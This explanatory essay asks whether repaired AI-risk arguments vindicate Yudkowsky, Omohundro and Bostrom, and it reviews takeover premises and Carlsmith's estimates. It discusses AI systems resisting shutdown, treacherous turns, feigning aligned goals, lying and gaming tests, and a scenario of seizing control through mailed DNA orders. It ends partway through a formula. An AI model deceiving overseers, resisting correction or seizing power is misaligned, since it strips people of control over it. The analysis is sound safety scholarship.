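# Whether a repaired AI risk argument vindicates the people who made the original

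## What is a repaired argument, and what could it vindicate?

Since the early 2000s, a small number of writers have argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity or permanently take away its control over its future. Three people did most to shape the early argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, wrote about the drives that goal-seeking machines would tend to share. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, made the case in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Critics later found faults in some of their premises, and other writers dropped or changed those premises while continuing to warn of disaster. If one of the newer arguments succeeds, does that show that the original authors judged well, and that people should listen to them now?

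*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a MIRI introduction to AI risk, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including scientific and military ones. Alignment is the task of making AI systems pursue what people value and intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of other harm that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

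People ask about the authors as well as their arguments because AI has advanced so far since they wrote. Around 2008 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, like most of his colleagues, thought Yudkowsky's worries comically premature. By 2025 he had concluded that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares saw further ahead than he did and that "the least I can do is update", as he wrote in a blog post named after their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Opponents also end up arguing about a person. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world, complained that the AI safety community has a central figure in Yudkowsky but no standard argument to answer. With many arguments and one central figure, people can easily treat a verdict on an argument as a verdict on him.

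### The inspector and the bridge

An invented case helps separate the two verdicts. A county inspector closes a suspension bridge, reasoning that the cables have corroded, so the deck has lost its support, so the bridge is unsafe. Engineers open the cable casings and find sound steel. A few months later, divers find that the current has carried away the gravel under one tower. The bridge was unsafe after all, and anyone can now give a good argument for keeping it closed: the foundations have gone, so the deck has lost its support, so the bridge is unsafe.

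Suppose the inspector had seen the deck sagging near that tower. She knew that decks sag when something above or below them is giving way, and she guessed that it was the cables because they usually fail first on bridges of this type. Her diagnosis was wrong, but the missing gravel had caused the sag she saw. If the foundations had been sound, she would have seen no sag and left the bridge open.

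Now suppose she saw nothing unusual. She has condemned every bridge on her round for twelve years, usually citing corrosion, and would have condemned this one whatever the state of the riverbed. If five bridges in every hundred are dangerous, she will be right about all five, but a county that acts on her word will also close ninety-five sound bridges.

The repaired case for closing the bridge is the same, word for word, whichever of these stories is true, so the county can't use it to tell which one is. It would have to read her field notes and look up what she had written about other bridges. Likewise, anyone who wants to judge Yudkowsky, Omohundro or Bostrom has to find out what they had noticed or worked out when they first wrote, and how they have fared on other questions. A sound argument for AI risk written in 2026 doesn't show either.

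The misdiagnosis matters even in the more flattering story. Closing the road was the right response to either defect, but a county that believed the notice would have spent its money on new cables. Adamczewski (2019) raised a similar practical concern in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, a study of how the case for working on AI changed. Adamczewski wanted people in the field to say which argument had persuaded them, partly because the answer could help them choose strategies.

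### Reconstruction, repair and replacement

A faithful reconstruction makes explicit what an author already meant and adds no new support. If the inspector's field notes mention the sag, a colleague may add it to her argument as a premise, because she was relying on it at the time. He may not add it if the notes mention only cables, even if it would have strengthened her argument.

A repair keeps the conclusion, or something close to it, and changes a premise or inference that failed. The divers' argument is a repair because it replaces her claim that the cables were corroded with the claim that gravel is missing, but keeps the middle step, that the deck has lost its support. That step is an essential premise, meaning that the argument doesn't support its conclusion without it.

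A replacement argument reaches a similar conclusion but shares no essential premise with the original. If a road engineer had found the parapets too low to stop a lorry going over the edge, the bridge would again have been unsafe, but for a reason unrelated to the inspector's argument.

Both repairs and replacements appear in the AI literature. Adamczewski identified three features of the case in *Superintelligence*: it located the danger in the alignment problem, assumed a discontinuous jump in an AI system's capabilities, and concluded that existential catastrophe was likely. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace later repaired the argument by dropping the jump and keeping the alignment problem. They argued that even if AI improves gradually, misaligned systems working throughout the economy would cause human values to fade from prominence. Other writers have pointed to deliberate misuse of AI,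 a higher chance of war between great powers, or competition that erodes what people value. None of these dangers comes from misalignment or depends crucially on a sudden jump, so arguments based on them are replacements.

As the premises changed, so did the conclusion. To Adamczewski, Christiano and Grace seemed to take no position on whether the harm they described would be existential, and he judged that dangers unrelated to alignment were rarely existential in scale. A repaired argument may therefore support a weaker conclusion than the original author claimed. Not every recent argument weakens its conclusion this much. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, examines an argument that advanced AI systems would, under certain assumptions, seek power in dangerous ways as a means to their goals.

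Whether a later argument counts as a repair depends partly on how broadly we word the original's premises. If we word the inspector's premise as "some part of the bridge is defective", even the argument from low parapets counts as a repair of hers. The same is true of early AI arguments. If their essential premise was that very capable machines would be hard to control, nearly every later argument shares it. But that premise alone would have given readers little reason to expect catastrophe, so a defender who words it this broadly leaves out much of the original argument.

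Sympathetic readers are the most likely to pass off a repair as a reconstruction. *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue* (Aikin and Casey, 2016) describes an "iron man" fallacy, the counterpart of the straw man, in which someone inappropriately reconstructs another person's argument as stronger than it was. The paper also holds that strengthening an argument is sometimes appropriate, and the bridge example gives one plausible way to tell when. The county should want the best argument anyone can build when deciding whether to reopen the road, but the inspector's own argument when deciding whether to promote her.

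### Four things a repair might vindicate

Vindicating the people who made an argument means showing that they judged well, which takes more than showing that their conclusion is true. People who say that a repair vindicates someone may mean that it vindicates the conclusion, the original argument, the author's reliability, or the decision to pursue the question at all.

The divers' survey does vindicate the inspector's conclusion. The engineers had already found the cables sound, which showed that the notice gave no good reason to close the bridge. A driver who took this as proof that the bridge was safe would have made the error Aberdein discusses in *The Fallacy Fallacy*, which is to suppose that the conclusion of a fallacious argument must be false.

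Even here, vindication depends on how strong the original conclusion was. If the inspector wrote that the bridge would certainly fall, and the divers put the chance at one in twenty, their finding supports closing the bridge but not her claim. Estimates of AI risk differ by at least that much. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, reported that Yudkowsky then put the chance of misaligned AI killing everyone at virtually 100%. Garfinkel put existential risk from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits of percent, which he still called extremely high. A repaired argument that justified Garfinkel's figure would leave Yudkowsky's far too high.

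The survey does not support the original argument, which depended on corroded cables, because the cables were sound. A reason that somebody else found ten years later cannot have been the author's reason at the time. Garfinkel applied the same reasoning to AI. He allowed that someone might be able to make very strong arguments for AI risk without assuming a sudden takeoff, a very rapid rise to overwhelming capability. But he thought the classic arguments did rely on that assumption, so if the authors had little justification for it when they wrote, they also had little justification for very high confidence in catastrophe. His inference is a good one if the assumption was essential, but the authors' defenders dispute that it was.

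A person's reliability on a kind of question is how closely their confident conclusions about it tend to match the truth. One bridge isn't enough to show this, because the inspector who condemns everything is right about that bridge too. The inspector who saw the sag has a better claim to reliability, because she would have passed a bridge that showed no sign of trouble. The county would still want to know how often she misses real danger and how often she mistakes an old, harmless sag for a new one.

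Vindicating the decision to pursue the question takes much less. A sagging deck, or even a modest chance of collapse, justifies sending down divers even if they find nothing wrong. Garfinkel took roughly this position on AI. He held that risks from misaligned AI plausibly deserve more attention than any other existential risk, which is consistent with his warning to readers against giving Yudkowsky's estimates extra weight. The inspector who condemns every bridge is a more awkward case. Her notice may have led the county to order a survey that was worth doing and saved lives, but she did not judge well in calling for it, because she had no better reason to ask for one at this bridge than at any other.

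### Credit and deference

Credit is praise for past reasoning or discovery. Deference is moving one's belief towards someone's view because they hold it, beyond what their arguments support. The inspector who saw the sag deserves credit for seeing it. When she condemns another bridge, the county might reasonably defer to her on whether something is wrong, and close the bridge until someone has surveyed it, without deferring to her on which part has failed.

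Garfinkel and Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, had a disagreement of this kind in the discussion beneath Garfinkel's post. Ngo objected that Yudkowsky had proved to be one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very hard subject. Garfinkel did not dispute that Yudkowsky was an unusually innovative thinker, but he denied that this settled whether people should give unusual weight to Yudkowsky's probabilities. Ngo answered that deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that innovation is good evidence for that decision.

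Deference can have large effects. In 2022 Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity", an essay that treated humanity's defeat by AI as all but certain. Garfinkel observed that it contained few substantial arguments but still had a considerable impact, far more, he thought, than a similar essay by anyone else would have had. If he is right, many readers were responding to the fact that Yudkowsky held this view.

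In practice the two are hard to separate. Aaronson gave two kinds of reason for changing his mind. The first was events, such as AI systems lying to people in pursuit of a goal and gaming the tests meant to measure them. Anyone can change their mind because of those events without deferring to Yudkowsky. The second was his own failure to see as far ahead as Yudkowsky and Soares, which is a reason to trust them. Even so, he still doubted that an AI's goals are independent of its abilities in the sense that matters in practice, and he suspected that their scenario of self-replicating nanotechnology overlooked practical bottlenecks.

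A cruder version of the inference reached a wide audience in November 2026, when Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, asked readers to choose between experts who sound reasonable and have been wrong for a decade and experts who sound insane and have been right. His main example of success is Daniel Kokotajlo, who predicted in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots. Those forecasts were good, but Kokotajlo was not one of the original authors, and Bregman himself says the successes were about AI capabilities. A reader who trusts Yudkowsky on extinction because of these successes has to assume that reliability carries over from one forecaster to another and from one kind of question to another.

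### Two ways for a repair to succeed

A repaired argument can succeed by surviving criticism, which means that informed people look for false premises and bad inferences and find none that matter. It can also succeed if its conclusion comes true. The second kind of success is easy to recognise for the bridge, because divers can inspect the gravel and, in the worst case, people see the deck fall into the river.

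At present, an argument for existential catastrophe can succeed only by surviving criticism, because the catastrophe has not happened. If it took the form of extinction, nobody would remain to check the prediction. The prediction is also usually conditional. Bensinger and colleagues expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like present methods. Nobody has yet built such a system, so the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence against them. If a campaign for caution succeeded and no catastrophe followed, that would not settle the matter either, because the caution might have prevented it.

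Survival under criticism is less secure, because it depends on who is criticising and when. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (November 2026) described rising alarm among people who fear an AI takeover, but added that many premises of their arguments "remain hotly contested". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepted that AI carries many real risks and is already doing harm, but dismissed the end-of-the-world scenarios as fantasies. For now, we are only supposing that some repair succeeds, and critics may still find a fatal flaw in it.

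An author's track record consists of predictions that events have settled, so a repaired argument that has only survived criticism adds nothing to the record of Yudkowsky, Omohundro or Bostrom. Their claims about how AI systems would develop and behave on the way to superintelligence are easier to check, because some of those systems now exist.

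## What did the original AI risk arguments claim, and where did they fail?

The early case for AI risk comes mainly from three texts. Yudkowsky drafted "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" in 2006, and it was published in 2008 as a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*. That same year, Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm. Bostrom later brought many of these ideas together in *Superintelligence*.

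1. *Discontinuity.* AI capability will jump suddenly, so that one system far outstrips all others.
2. *Decisive strategic advantage.* A system with that kind of lead could take control of the world, whatever anyone did to resist.
3. *Goal-directedness.* The system will pursue some final goal consistently, choosing whatever actions it expects to serve that goal best.
4. *Orthogonality.* Intelligence does not bring good goals with it. Almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal.
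5. *Misalignment.* The builders will probably fail to give the system a goal that is safe for humans, because few goals are safe and they will have no chance to learn from a mistake.
6. *Instrumental convergence.* Most final goals give the system reason to gather resources, to keep itself running and to stop people from changing its goal.

The conclusion is that existential catastrophe is the default outcome, meaning the one to expect unless somebody solves the alignment problem first.

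Bostrom's best-known example, a machine whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible, shows what each premise contributes. If orthogonality holds, the machine could be brilliant and still care about nothing except paperclips. Instrumental convergence explains why that would be dangerous. The machine would make fewer paperclips if someone switched it off, and more if it had more metal and energy, so it has reason to resist shutdown and acquire resources. It could harm people without hating them because, as Yudkowsky put it in his chapter, "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else". Because the machine is goal-directed, it acts on these reasons whenever it can. Its decisive strategic advantage means that nobody can stop it, and the sudden jump explains how it got so far ahead before anyone had seen a weaker machine go wrong. Together, these premises make a catastrophe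 possible. It becomes likely if, as the misalignment premise holds, the machine people actually build also has a goal that leaves no room for them.

Critics have attacked every one of these premises. Some criticisms show that a premise is false. Others show that it is unsupported, meaning that the author gave reasons too weak to justify his confidence in it. Still others show that it is unargued, meaning that the conclusion depends on it but the author gave no real reason for it. A false premise doesn't necessarily reflect badly on its author, because the evidence against it may have arrived later, as it did when engineers opened the cable casings on the inspector's bridge. An unsupported premise reveals more about his judgment, since a careful reader could have found the weakness on the day of publication. An unargued premise is harder to interpret, because he may have had good reasons that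 he never wrote down.

### The sudden jump

Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting a jump was recursive self-improvement. An AI that is good at designing AI can redesign itself, the new version is better at designing AI, and so on. He compared this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission sets off. If *k* is below one, the reaction dies away. The physicists added material slowly and steadily, but once *k* passed one and reached 1.0006, the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes.

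The analogy replaces fissions with self-improvements. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 more, the process stops after a total of about 1,700 improvements (1/(1 − 0.9994)). If each leads to 1.0006 more, the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky concluded that the curve of self-improvement may show a huge leap even if the underlying progress is smooth.

But this reasoning leaves out how long each generation takes. The reactor's intensity doubled in two minutes because a generation of neutrons lasted about a tenth of a second on average. Two minutes therefore held 1,200 generations, and 1.0006 multiplied by itself 1,200 times is roughly two. Yudkowsky himself noted that this average depended on a small share of delayed neutrons, which the by-products of fission emit some ten seconds later. If the reaction had not needed them, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second,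 with *k* unchanged. If a generation were instead a round of AI research that took a month, doubling would take a century with the same *k*. The value of *k* for AI might be far higher than 1.0006, but the analogy gives no way to estimate it.

Grace (2022) argued in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that feedback loops run at very different rates, and that technology has long helped people improve technology without an explosion. Anyone who is confident of doom because AI could improve AI needs evidence that this loop is fast.

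Yudkowsky also argued from human evolution. Selection pressure on our ancestors was fairly steady, and human brains are only about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, yet humans went from caves to skyscrapers in very little evolutionary time. He suggested that AI might cross a similar threshold. Grace replied that the small differences between humans and other apes may have mattered because they helped people communicate, and that even if one powerful mental innovation did separate us from chimpanzees, AI researchers might not find it at the same point in their progress.

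*Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) is an interview in which Garfinkel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a smoother path to advanced AI than the "brain in a box", a single system that leaps ahead of a world with little other advanced AI. On the smoother path, AI systems manage a few more human tasks each year. Individual systems may also gradually come to handle a wider range of tasks, work more independently and plan further ahead. By the time some system can do everything a person can, it may already be far better than people at most things, and it will share the world with many other very capable systems.

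His picture is an alternative to the jump but does not refute it. Yudkowsky can fairly reply that the physicists also saw only steady progress until *k* passed one, though this also means that steady progress gives him no evidence of a threshold ahead.

The discontinuity premise was unsupported. Yudkowsky's reasons made a jump a serious possibility, but he went further and wrote that sharp jumps were "possible, likely, and constitute the dominant probability". He admitted in the same sentence that he could not calculate this from any confirmed theory. He had argued over it at length with the economist Robin Hanson, and the two later collected their blog posts and a 2011 debate in a book. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) treated the returns on reinvesting intelligence in more intelligence as a set of open questions that had received little attention. He deserves credit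 for saying so, but those questions must have been open in 2008 too.

Yudkowsky's defenders have a better reply than the reactor example. He also argued for assuming large jumps because that was the cautious assumption and because it discouraged people from building AI they did not understand. A bridge built for lorries will also carry cars, and he wrote that if no jump came, people could switch to a strategy of making most AI systems safe. This is a sensible safety margin, but designing a bridge for heavy lorries does not show that one is on its way. The claim that catastrophe is the default outcome depends on a forecast that large jumps will happen.

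The question has since reopened because AI systems now do some of the work of developing their successors, an early form of the loop that Yudkowsky could only imagine in 2006. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from humans doing almost all of the research to AI doing all of it. He says the process could explode, merely multiply the speed of progress, or quickly fizzle out. Bensinger and colleagues expect it to be fast because AI already writes prose and code far faster than any human, and engineers can redesign software quickly, even after release.

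These developments make fast progress more plausible than it looked when Garfinkel and Grace were writing. They give less support to the rest of the premise, that one system will far outstrip all others. If several companies speed up their research in the same way, AI might improve extraordinarily fast without any one system getting far ahead.

### One dominant system and no second try

The jump matters so much because other parts of the argument depend on it. Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* traces these connections through *Superintelligence*. The most obvious is with decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let an AI dominate the world. An AI only slightly ahead of its rivals would still have to reckon with them, and Bostrom relied on a jump to provide the larger lead.

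Adamczewski found that the same assumption of a sudden jump in AI progress supported the claim that people could not solve the alignment problem by trial and error. If AI improves gradually, developers can watch weaker systems fail and correct the fault before stronger ones arrive, but after a sudden jump, the first serious failure may be one they cannot recover from. The jump also made what Bostrom called a "treacherous turn" more likely, in which an AI that behaved well while it was weak turns against its makers once it is strong enough to win. With gradual progress, some systems would presumably try this too early, or lie clumsily, and get caught.

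Garfinkel drew similar lessons about smooth change. People who can see a change coming have time to do useful research and set up institutions, and they are likely to meet mild versions of a safety problem before extreme ones. He did not think this settled the matter, because people have long seen climate change coming and still have not dealt with it adequately. But he thought the world was much better off for having had the warning.

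The main reply is that seeing a fault is easier than fixing it. An AI system might be visibly misaligned and still useful enough for companies to keep selling it. A run of accidents might lead to a ban in one country and a faster programme in another, with each side citing the accidents in its favour. So without the jump, the claim that trial and error would fail could still be true, but it lacks an argument, because nobody had said how slow progress must be for people to learn in time.

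Yudkowsky had another reason to distrust testing, and it depends less on speed. He told a story, which he warned might be apocryphal, about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. They used fifty photographs of tanks among trees and fifty of trees alone, and the network then sorted another hundred photographs perfectly. When the army tried the network, it did no better than chance. The researchers had taken all their photographs of tanks on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognise cloudy weather.

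In the same way, he argued, an AI that learns to value smiling human faces might behave well while making people happy is its only way to produce smiles. Once it is powerful enough to fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces, it may do that instead. Tests on the weak system would not reveal the difference. This argument holds up better than the treacherous turn if progress is slow, because at some point an AI would still become able to overpower its makers, and no earlier test could fully reproduce that change. Slow progress would still help by letting developers test many more conditions first.

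Yudkowsky argued that the leading AI could take over partly because it could think much faster than people. He claimed that a mind could physically run a million times as fast as a human brain, completing a year of thinking in 31 seconds. He imagined it learning to design proteins, emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, tricking somebody into mixing the contents of the vials, and so developing molecular nanotechnology within about a week. He acknowledged that this pathway was only something he had thought of. If an AI could advance that quickly, even a tiny lead might be enough to take over. In one of his scenarios, the winning AI is three days ahead of its rival in solving protein folding and six hours ahead in reaching nanotechnology.

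Grace doubted that individual intelligence brings this sort of power. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean because of what millions of other people have discovered and built. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the exceptional mathematician John von Neumann working on it. An AI somewhat cleverer than a person would therefore probably not out-invent a whole society.

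This is a good objection if the AI is somewhat cleverer than one person. It is weaker if the AI is Yudkowsky's million-fold mind, or if a very large number of AI systems work together. Grace accepted that enough AI labour could take over the world, but she thought how much was an empirical question that the argument had not addressed. Critics have not shown that an AI with a big enough lead would fail to gain control. But the early authors did not argue for how big the lead would have to be, and the story about vials sent by post does not establish it.

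### From consistency to goals

Omohundro's reason for expecting an advanced AI to pursue a single goal came from the economic theory of rational choice. An agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples will pay a penny to swap a pear for a banana, another to swap the banana for an apple, and a third to swap the apple for a pear. It then has the fruit it started with and three fewer pennies.

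Coherence theorems turn this idea into mathematics. The best-known is due to von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose that an agent's preferences between gambles meet a few conditions, one of which is that they never run in a circle. Then we can assign each outcome *x* a number *u*(*x*), its utility, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the highest expected utility. For a gamble that yields outcomes *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, this is *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + …

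Omohundro argued that self-improving systems would clarify their goals, represent them as utility functions and try to behave like the rational agents of economics. He thought almost all of them would then protect those functions from change. In his later *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he reasoned that every irrationality in a system is an opportunity for improvement, so systems will become more rational as they gain resources.

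The theorems are true, but they don't show this. They describe agents whose preferences are already consistent, and they don't imply that a system with inconsistent preferences will make them consistent. They also don't restrict what the utility function can be about. If it gives the highest utility to following a certain list of rules, a machine that mindlessly follows those rules is a perfect maximiser, and it need not try to control anything.

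Grace imagined a household robot of this sort, made of a huge number of instructions such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It might tidy a house reliably without ever looking for new ways to tidy it, and without any rule that led it to think about improving itself. She also pointed out that a system that tries to become consistent may fail. Suppose the fruit trader likes oranges exactly as much as bananas. It notices that it sometimes ranks oranges above pears and sometimes below, and decides to value the two equally. It now likes bananas, oranges and pears equally, but it still prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, so its preferences are still circular.

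The inference from coherence to goal-directedness was therefore unsupported, and one version of it may be false. Omohundro claimed that certain drives would appear in sufficiently advanced systems "of any design". That claim is too strong if a very capable system could work like Grace's robot. Omohundro could reply that he was describing goal-seeking systems, and he did say that designers might counteract the drives. Even so, a reader in 2008 could have noticed that a theorem about consistent preferences is not enough to support a prediction about machines, so the mistake was a fault in the reasoning rather than bad luck.

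A more practical reason to expect goal-directed AI is that people will pay for systems that can work out for themselves how to reach an objective, because these save their owners from having to plan. Grace accepted this, but she noted that buyers will prefer something tamer if single-minded maximisers are as hard to handle as the argument claims. In one of the safe futures she sketched in 2022, there was little demand for systems that try to bring about results in the world. Companies have since built and sold many AI agents that do exactly this, so that future now looks less likely. However, an agent that books flights is still far from one that would take extreme measures to achieve its goal.

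### From possible goals to likely goals

Orthogonality has held up well as a claim about what is possible. Yudkowsky asked readers to picture a map of all possible minds on which the whole human species is a tiny dot. He suggested that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. Aaronson's doubt was about what happens in practice, so it doesn't refute the claim about what is possible.

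Even if almost any goal is possible, it doesn't follow that a bad goal is likely. Garfinkel compared this inference to predicting that aeroplanes will fly with their windows open. A plane with ten windows, each open or closed, has 1,024 possible combinations, and only one has every window closed. But engineers don't choose combinations at random, so to predict what they will build, we have to know what the building process selects for. Similarly, if AI development tends to select for harmless goals, the number of possible harmful goals hardly matters.

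This criticism is decisive against counting possible goals, but less so against Yudkowsky, who had warned readers in his draft against generalising over all possible minds. He argued that good results need something that selects for them. Biologists before the 1960s had expected natural selection to do all sorts of nice things and were disappointed, because nothing in the process selected for niceness. Both men thought the process matters, but they differed over how much to expect from it. An engineer can see that a window is closed, whereas a developer sees how an AI behaves in tests, and the tank story is a warning that many different goals might produce the same good behaviour.

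Garfinkel also objected to the assumption that developers build capability and goals separately. In machine learning, a system that learns to fly a helicopter gets its skill and its tendency to keep the helicopter in the air from the same training. In the view he criticised, somebody creates a powerful intelligence and then writes down a goal for it, and the written goal is bound to leave out something vital because human preferences are so intricate. But nobody can write down exactly how to recognise a face either, and developers still train systems that do it well, so Garfinkel asked why they could not train systems to grasp human preferences too.

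Grace made a related point about Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile. He had argued that leaving one component out of a description of what people want, such as their dislike of boredom, may lead to a future that nobody would want. Grace replied that you could say the same of faces, since a face without a nose looks dreadful. But while a child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, AI systems that have learned from photographs almost never do.

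Insofar as the early case assumed that developers would write goals in by hand, it was wrong about the leading systems. This is the clearest factual error in the set, but it reflects least badly on Yudkowsky and Omohundro, because deep learning took over the field only after they had written. Yudkowsky also wasn't wholly committed to the assumption. His draft called the division between capability and motive "a useful slice but an anthropomorphic one", and the tanks and the smiley faces are both examples of training going wrong. Whether he ever thought that an AI would fail to understand human wishes is a separate and bitter dispute.

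Grace called the distance between human values and the values an AI ends up with *d*. People's values differ, and we don't usually regard a future shaped by someone else's values as a catastrophe, so *d* need not be zero. Anyone arguing for doom has to show how small *d* must be to avoid catastrophe and that training will not make it that small. Grace could think of two things that would make *d* larger. One is a shortage of training examples, which developers can address with more data. The other is that training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the goals its makers want until it is free to pursue its own, in which case *d* could be any size.

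Defenders of the original argument rely mostly on this last possibility. If it is common, Grace's comparison with faces is not very reassuring, since such a system would look right in every test. But early readers had no estimate of how common it would be. The original argument made a good case that a misaligned goal is possible, but not that one is likely enough to make catastrophe the default.

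### How much power a goal calls for

Instrumental convergence is the most robust of the original premises. Almost any ambitious goal seems easier for an agent to achieve if it has more resources and stays switched on. But the agent's reason to want more power may be weak.

Suppose that an AI can achieve a result worth *C* to it by working within the limits people set. If it tries to seize control, it has a probability *p* of succeeding, which is worth *W*, and otherwise it fails and gets *L*. It does better by trying only if

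*pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* > *C*.

Instrumental convergence gives us grounds to think that *W* is greater than *C*, but not to estimate the size of the difference or the value of *p*. If *W* is 100, *C* is 90 and failure is worth nothing, the AI should make the attempt only if *p*, its chance of success, is above 90%.

The assumption of a decisive strategic advantage used to fill this gap in the argument. If an AI is so far ahead that nobody can resist it, *p* is close to one, and almost any surplus of *W* over *C* is enough. When critics removed the support for a sudden jump, they also weakened the step from wanting some power to taking all of it, even though instrumental convergence is not a claim about how fast AI will improve.

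Grace illustrated the point with her own love life. Ruling the universe might help her find romance, other things being equal, but it would take so much effort and so many resources that the plan isn't worth considering. She granted that taking over would probably be easier for an AI than for her, but the question is whether it would be easy enough to make takeover the obvious plan. Time matters too, since an AI that cares only about winning its current timed chess game has no use for ruling the universe.

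Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne raise a similar doubt about extinction. A state that seeks power need not obliterate its competitors, since it may give at least some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. They think the exact force of instrumental convergence arguments is still under investigation. So the original arguments supported the tendency well, at least for systems that pursue large and lasting goals, but gave no argument for how strong it would be. Defenders can reply that *p* will rise as AI systems become more capable and people hand more of the economy over to them, and that it only has to become high enough once. Joseph Carlsmith and others later tried to estimate the probabilities of steps of this kind.

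Grace finished by rewriting the whole argument with "corporations" in place of "AI systems", and found that it read almost as well. Corporations pursue goals, those goals differ from what people in general want, and corporations have far more power than any individual. They do real damage, but hardly anyone expects them to exterminate us. This may be because they consist of humans, or because they are not clever or consistent enough. Grace objected that the argument as people usually gave it did not mention these reasons. Once it does, the conclusion depends on how much more intelligent and consistent than a corporation an AI would be. Given the gaps she found in 2022, she thought existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but could not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

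## What do the repaired arguments change, and do they succeed?

Most of the gaps Grace found were questions of how much or how likely. A year earlier, Joseph Carlsmith had tried to answer such questions in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by giving a probability for every step of the argument. Carlsmith, a philosopher, was then working for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk.

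### Carlsmith's six steps

His argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to work out what they would gain from having power over people. He called them APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. He argued that by 2070:

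1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive enough to deploy (40%).
4. Some of the deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage between them (65%).
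5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps coming true, so we can multiply them: 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051. Carlsmith therefore put the chance of this kind of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%.

He gave only 40% to the claim about alignment. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, but developers may only need one that behaves well in the situations it actually meets. They can also limit its abilities, monitor it and test it before release.

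He also thought the world might recover from a trillion dollars of damage. That is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and a sixteenth of one estimate of Covid-19's cost to the United States. Nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power, and a series of AI disasters might likewise lead to recalls, new laws or bans. But he was pessimistic about international cooperation and warned that careful developers would fall behind reckless ones if safety made their systems less capable or more expensive.

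Carlsmith kept the idea that a capable planner with the wrong objectives has reason to seek power. He relied much less than earlier writers on a sudden jump, on recursive self-improvement or on one system dominating the world. In his argument, many systems could together disempower humanity even if none could do it alone. They might harm people for competing with them or trying to stop them, even if they had no use for the atoms in our bodies. He also avoided relying on utility functions, so the trouble with Omohundro's use of the coherence theorems doesn't affect his argument. His main reason for expecting AI systems that plan was that planning is useful, which Grace also accepted.

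He warned readers not to put too much weight on the numbers. When he tried low and high values for each step, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no new figures for the separate steps.

Some people distrust this whole method because of a problem Yudkowsky named the "multiple stage fallacy", which Carlsmith cited. People hesitate to call any single step nearly certain, so the more steps a writer lists, the lower the total comes out. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, and twelve give 28%. People may also fail to imagine that the earlier steps have happened when they judge a later one. For example, someone picturing today's world may doubt that AI could disempower humanity, but the question is about a world where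 AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage.

Carlsmith responded to this objection by redoing his estimate with three steps instead of six, and he again got about 5%. This is a weak check because he already knew his first answer, as he partly admitted. His better reply was that an argument with few steps can leave unstated some assumptions that a longer one would make explicit. He also pointed out that catastrophe could happen without one of his steps, and he would have added a percentage point or two for this.

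### A theorem about keeping options open

Carlsmith's argument depends on instrumental convergence. Without it, a misaligned AI might do damage as a faulty power station does, and have no reason to resist being fixed. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to give this premise a mathematical basis, partly in response to critics who thought that people who fear power-hungry machines are projecting human instincts onto them.

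They used a standard model of an agent that acts for rewards, the Markov decision process. The agent is always in some state, its actions move it from one state to another, and a reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy would collect more reward. Turner and his colleagues defined the agent's power in a state *s* as its ability to do well under many different reward functions:

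POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

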